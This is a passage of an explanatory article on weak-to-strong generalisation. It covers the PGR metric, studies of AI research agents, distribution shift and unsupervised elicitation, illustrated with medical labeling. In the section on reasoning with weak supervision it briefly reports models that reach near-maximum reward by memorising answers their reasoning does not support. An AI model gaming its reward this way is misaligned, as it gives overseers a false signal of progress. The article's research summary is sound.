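In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this with two models. A weak model stands in for the human expert and labels the training data. A stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers test whether it outperforms the weak model, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation.

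A stronger model can learn from a weaker teacher's labels because it may already have the relevant knowledge from earlier training and need the labels only to show it which task to perform. But it can still copy the teacher's consistent mistakes, just as it can copy those of a faulty script.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it using the same strong model trained on correct labels as a ceiling:

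PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that scores 58% has a PGR of −0.1 because it did worse than its teacher.

PGR becomes misleading when the teacher performs almost as well as the ceiling, because the gap it divides by is then close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5%, which a small gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 points would produce.

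#### Results with and without true labels

Results vary widely between tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, with GPT-2 as the teacher, an established method had a PGR of 61% on science questions and −11% on yes-or-no reading questions. Relying on weak labels more selectively raised these to 65% and 15%. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly uses a small set of correct labels to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust. A medical laboratory could have a panel of doctors label that small set, which would be much cheaper than having them label everything.

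In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding.

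However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each one scored against the true labels. A laboratory with unreliable medical labels has no such score to guide its search. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could be noise. They suspect a flaw in how they adapted the method, so this single attempt doesn't settle whether the approach works on large models.

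#### When the questions change

In most of these experiments, the test questions resemble the training questions. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one set of preference labels and tested them on other sets of the same broad kind, such as harmlessness labels. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on familiar data but by only 0.52 on another dataset. Keeping the student's internal representations close to the original model's usually helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues also found that students often did worse than their teachers when the data changed.

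Medicine changes in this way. After a new drug or guideline is introduced, the questions patients ask differ from the data labeled before it. Neither study tested medical questions, but both give reason to recheck a reward model after a major change in practice.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A laboratory could also train on questions whose answers doctors can check and hope that the model improves on those they can't. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested this on six benchmarks, with questions sorted into ten levels of difficulty. Training on easy questions helped less and less as the test questions became harder. Training a model to calculate risk scores may therefore prepare it poorly for weighing conflicting trials.

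The model's earlier training also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that some models quickly earned nearly the maximum reward by memorising answers that their reasoning did not support. Training models on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their ability to generalise. If the reward has stopped rising while scores on other tests stay flat, the model may be memorising answers.

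Some researchers use no human labels and instead look for answers that are consistent according to the model itself. This can help when the model is more accurate than the people who would label the data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. The method failed when the researchers wanted a preference that the model had no basis for inferring, such as one for poems that mention the sun.

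*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither approach was reliable. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal activity while the model judged which of two numbers was larger, then used the classifier to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems. They also made the test harder by adding a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. All the existing methods did significantly worse on data with this kind of complication. A patient who says that antibiotics cured a friend's child would add a similar distraction to a medical question.

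The deeper problem is telling whether the training has carried over. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that researchers can't measure improvement on a task if they can't judge performance on it. Their subject is AI safety research, where a wrong conclusion may not be noticed until it has done serious harm. The problem is less severe in medicine, where later trials settle some disputes.

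Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. In medicine, these would be questions that a new trial or review has just answered. A laboratory could give a model only the earlier evidence and see whether training on checkable questions had made it better at judging how far to trust it. A good answer to the parent's question, based on the evidence from 2011, would still be "insufficient". The test should therefore reward well-judged uncertainty across many questions, not just correct guesses about what the next trial found.
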